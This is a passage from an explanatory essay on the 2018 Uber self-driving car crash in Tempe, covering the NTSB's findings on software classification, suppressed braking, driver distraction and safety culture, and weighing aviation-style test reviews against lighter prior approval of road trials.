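| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged | Began to steer |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman died at the scene.

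The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the best evidence that she was crossing the road. A correct classification alone would not have led the software to predict that she would cross there, because its designers had not included crossing between junctions among the goals it assigned to pedestrians. It could sometimes predict such a crossing by tracking a pedestrian steadily.

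Uber held back the braking because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard for nothing. It had reason to worry, since other vehicles had hit its test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents it recorded between September 2016 and March 2018, though NTSB does not attribute those crashes to needless braking. During the one-second pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the driver took over, but it did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the danger remained afterwards, the software would brake firmly only when it could avoid the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

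Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. Uber also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. If the car had started braking then, within both limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the software's late recognition of the danger mattered more than the pause.

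Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But a British test of the same model of car with a dummy also showed that the system could avoid the dummy or significantly slow the car. Uber had disabled the system because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. By December 2018, engineers from the two companies had solved both problems.

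The safety driver had a television programme streaming on a phone throughout the trip and looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. The investigators named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

They also blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber's automated driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one because a tablet had made it easier to record events. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the supervisors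 who did check found 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

Better selection and training would not obviously have prevented the crash. The driver had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the loop 73 times with the software in control, and had received a performance award. The company lacked a reliable way to find out that the driver had stopped watching the road.

### What a hazard analysis could have exposed

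The following judgements benefit from hindsight. The right question is easy to think of once investigators have found the answer, and an analysis before the crash would have raised many other concerns that never led to an accident.

| Weakness | Question that could have exposed it | Chance of finding it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross between junctions | Can the software predict everything that safety drivers train for? | High |
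| The software discarded an object's history after reclassifying it | What happens to the prediction when the classification changes? | Moderate; it needed an engineer who knew the tracking code |
| The software held back braking without alerting the driver | When is it unsafe not to brake, and how does the driver find out? | High |
| Volvo's braking was off | Which protections did the car lose when Uber added its system? | High |
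| One driver might stop watching | What happens if the driver looks away for five seconds? | Very high |
| Nobody had safety as their main job | Who checks that the safeguards work, and who can stop the trial? | Moderate; a company without such a person may not commission the analysis |

The company already knew about most of these separately. Its drivers routinely encountered people crossing between junctions, and its trainers used dummies to prepare them for this. Engineers held back the braking and disabled Volvo's system, and managers removed the second crew member. Each decision had a practical reason and relied on the remaining driver to deal with the consequences.

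An analysis of the whole trial would probably have shown how much depended on the safety driver. The team could also have found this without STPA, by listing "safety driver is distracted" as a cause in an ordinary worksheet and then checking which other safeguards still worked. Nobody was likely to predict the exact sequence of classifications, but the team only needed to ask what would protect a pedestrian if the software failed to recognise one while the driver was looking down.

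Finding the weakness might not have been enough, because managers who wanted more cars on the road could have answered that the company already banned phones. The best reply would have been to cite the 18 violations.

### Which aviation practices carry over

The greatest difference from a test range is that the public is present. A range safety officer can close airspace and keep people out from under it. On the stretch of road where the Tempe crash happened, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day, and about 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound lanes. Unlike a test pilot, who knows the risks, none of these people had agreed to take part. A manager who accepts the residual risk of a road trial therefore accepts it largely on behalf of strangers, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to review the decision.

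Cars have an advantage over fixed-wing aircraft because they can usually stop. From 25 mph, this takes less than two seconds once the brakes are fully on. A stop can still be dangerous on a fast road, across a railway line or in front of a fire engine. California now collects data on vehicles that become stuck and on hard braking. The braking data need careful interpretation, because a company might suppress braking to report fewer hard stops, as Uber did for other reasons.

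Test fleets also accumulate hours much faster than a single aircraft. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, and its Volvo test cars all used the same system. If a fault causes a dangerous event once in 10,000 hours of operation, one test aircraft flying two hours a week would take about 96 years to reach that total, while 40 cars each driving 40 hours a week would take just over six weeks. The company can learn much faster with a fleet, but one bad update also puts every car at risk at once. It should send new software to a few cars first, preferably with two people in each, and keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

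Most of the thinking behind a test safety review also applies to road vehicles. A developer can analyse the trial as well as the vehicle, have people outside the project question it, increase speed and complexity gradually, and test each safeguard before relying on it. It can also pause testing after an unexpected event until someone independent agrees to restart it. After the crash, Uber moved its operational safety and training teams out of operations and into a separate safety department, and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

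Other flight-test practices would need to change. Control room staff can give one aircraft their full attention for a two-hour flight, but few companies could afford that for 40 cars all day, so much of the monitoring of drivers and software would have to be automatic. A chase vehicle would add traffic and could do little to stop the test car hitting a pedestrian. The review timetable at Edwards would be too slow for weekly updates.

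Airworthiness approval is the hardest aviation practice to copy for road vehicles, because there is no settled way to measure whether software recognises pedestrians well enough. Aviation authorities have the same difficulty with learned software, but they can limit the risk by keeping the aircraft over unpopulated land.

### The case for lighter prior approval

Developers who want less regulation before testing have a reasonable argument. If there is no accepted measure of whether driving software is safe, an agency that has to approve it may end up judging the paperwork instead. Slow approval could also leave a known fault in cars on the road while the fix awaits approval. With an attentive driver and working brakes, an early trial may not be much more dangerous than ordinary driving. Automated cars could eventually prevent many deaths if they become safer than human drivers, so on this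 view a year's delay would also lead to deaths, although nobody could identify the victims.

Strict rules can also move testing elsewhere. According to Carrier Atlas, many companies based in California tested their heaviest trucks in states such as Texas because California offered no clear way to get permission. Poorly chosen metrics can make testing less safe. California used to require annual reports of how often the automation disengaged, and critics warned that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

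This argument is fairly strong against requiring approval of every version of the software, but much weaker against reviewing the trial. It assumes an attentive driver and working brakes, and Uber had neither a reliable way to keep its driver attentive nor software that would brake hard when it recognised the danger. A reviewer could have discovered both problems without any agreed measure of how well software recognises pedestrians. The NTSB recommended this kind of review to the states, in which the developer submits an application explaining how it will manage crash risk and inattentive drivers, and a group of experts evaluates it.

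Pennsylvania's experience suggests that such a review need not drive companies away. Its permit was voluntary in 2019, yet all six companies testing there had applied for one. The state asked each company for more information or clarification before granting the permit.

A sensible compromise would be to approve the protections around the software, much as the X-62A team could fly new agents within a fixed safety system. After running its own tests, a developer could then update its driving software as often as it liked within the approved area and speed. It would need a new review before changing the emergency braking, driver monitoring, number of people in the car or maximum speed. Under that rule, Uber would have needed a review before it removed the second person from the car.
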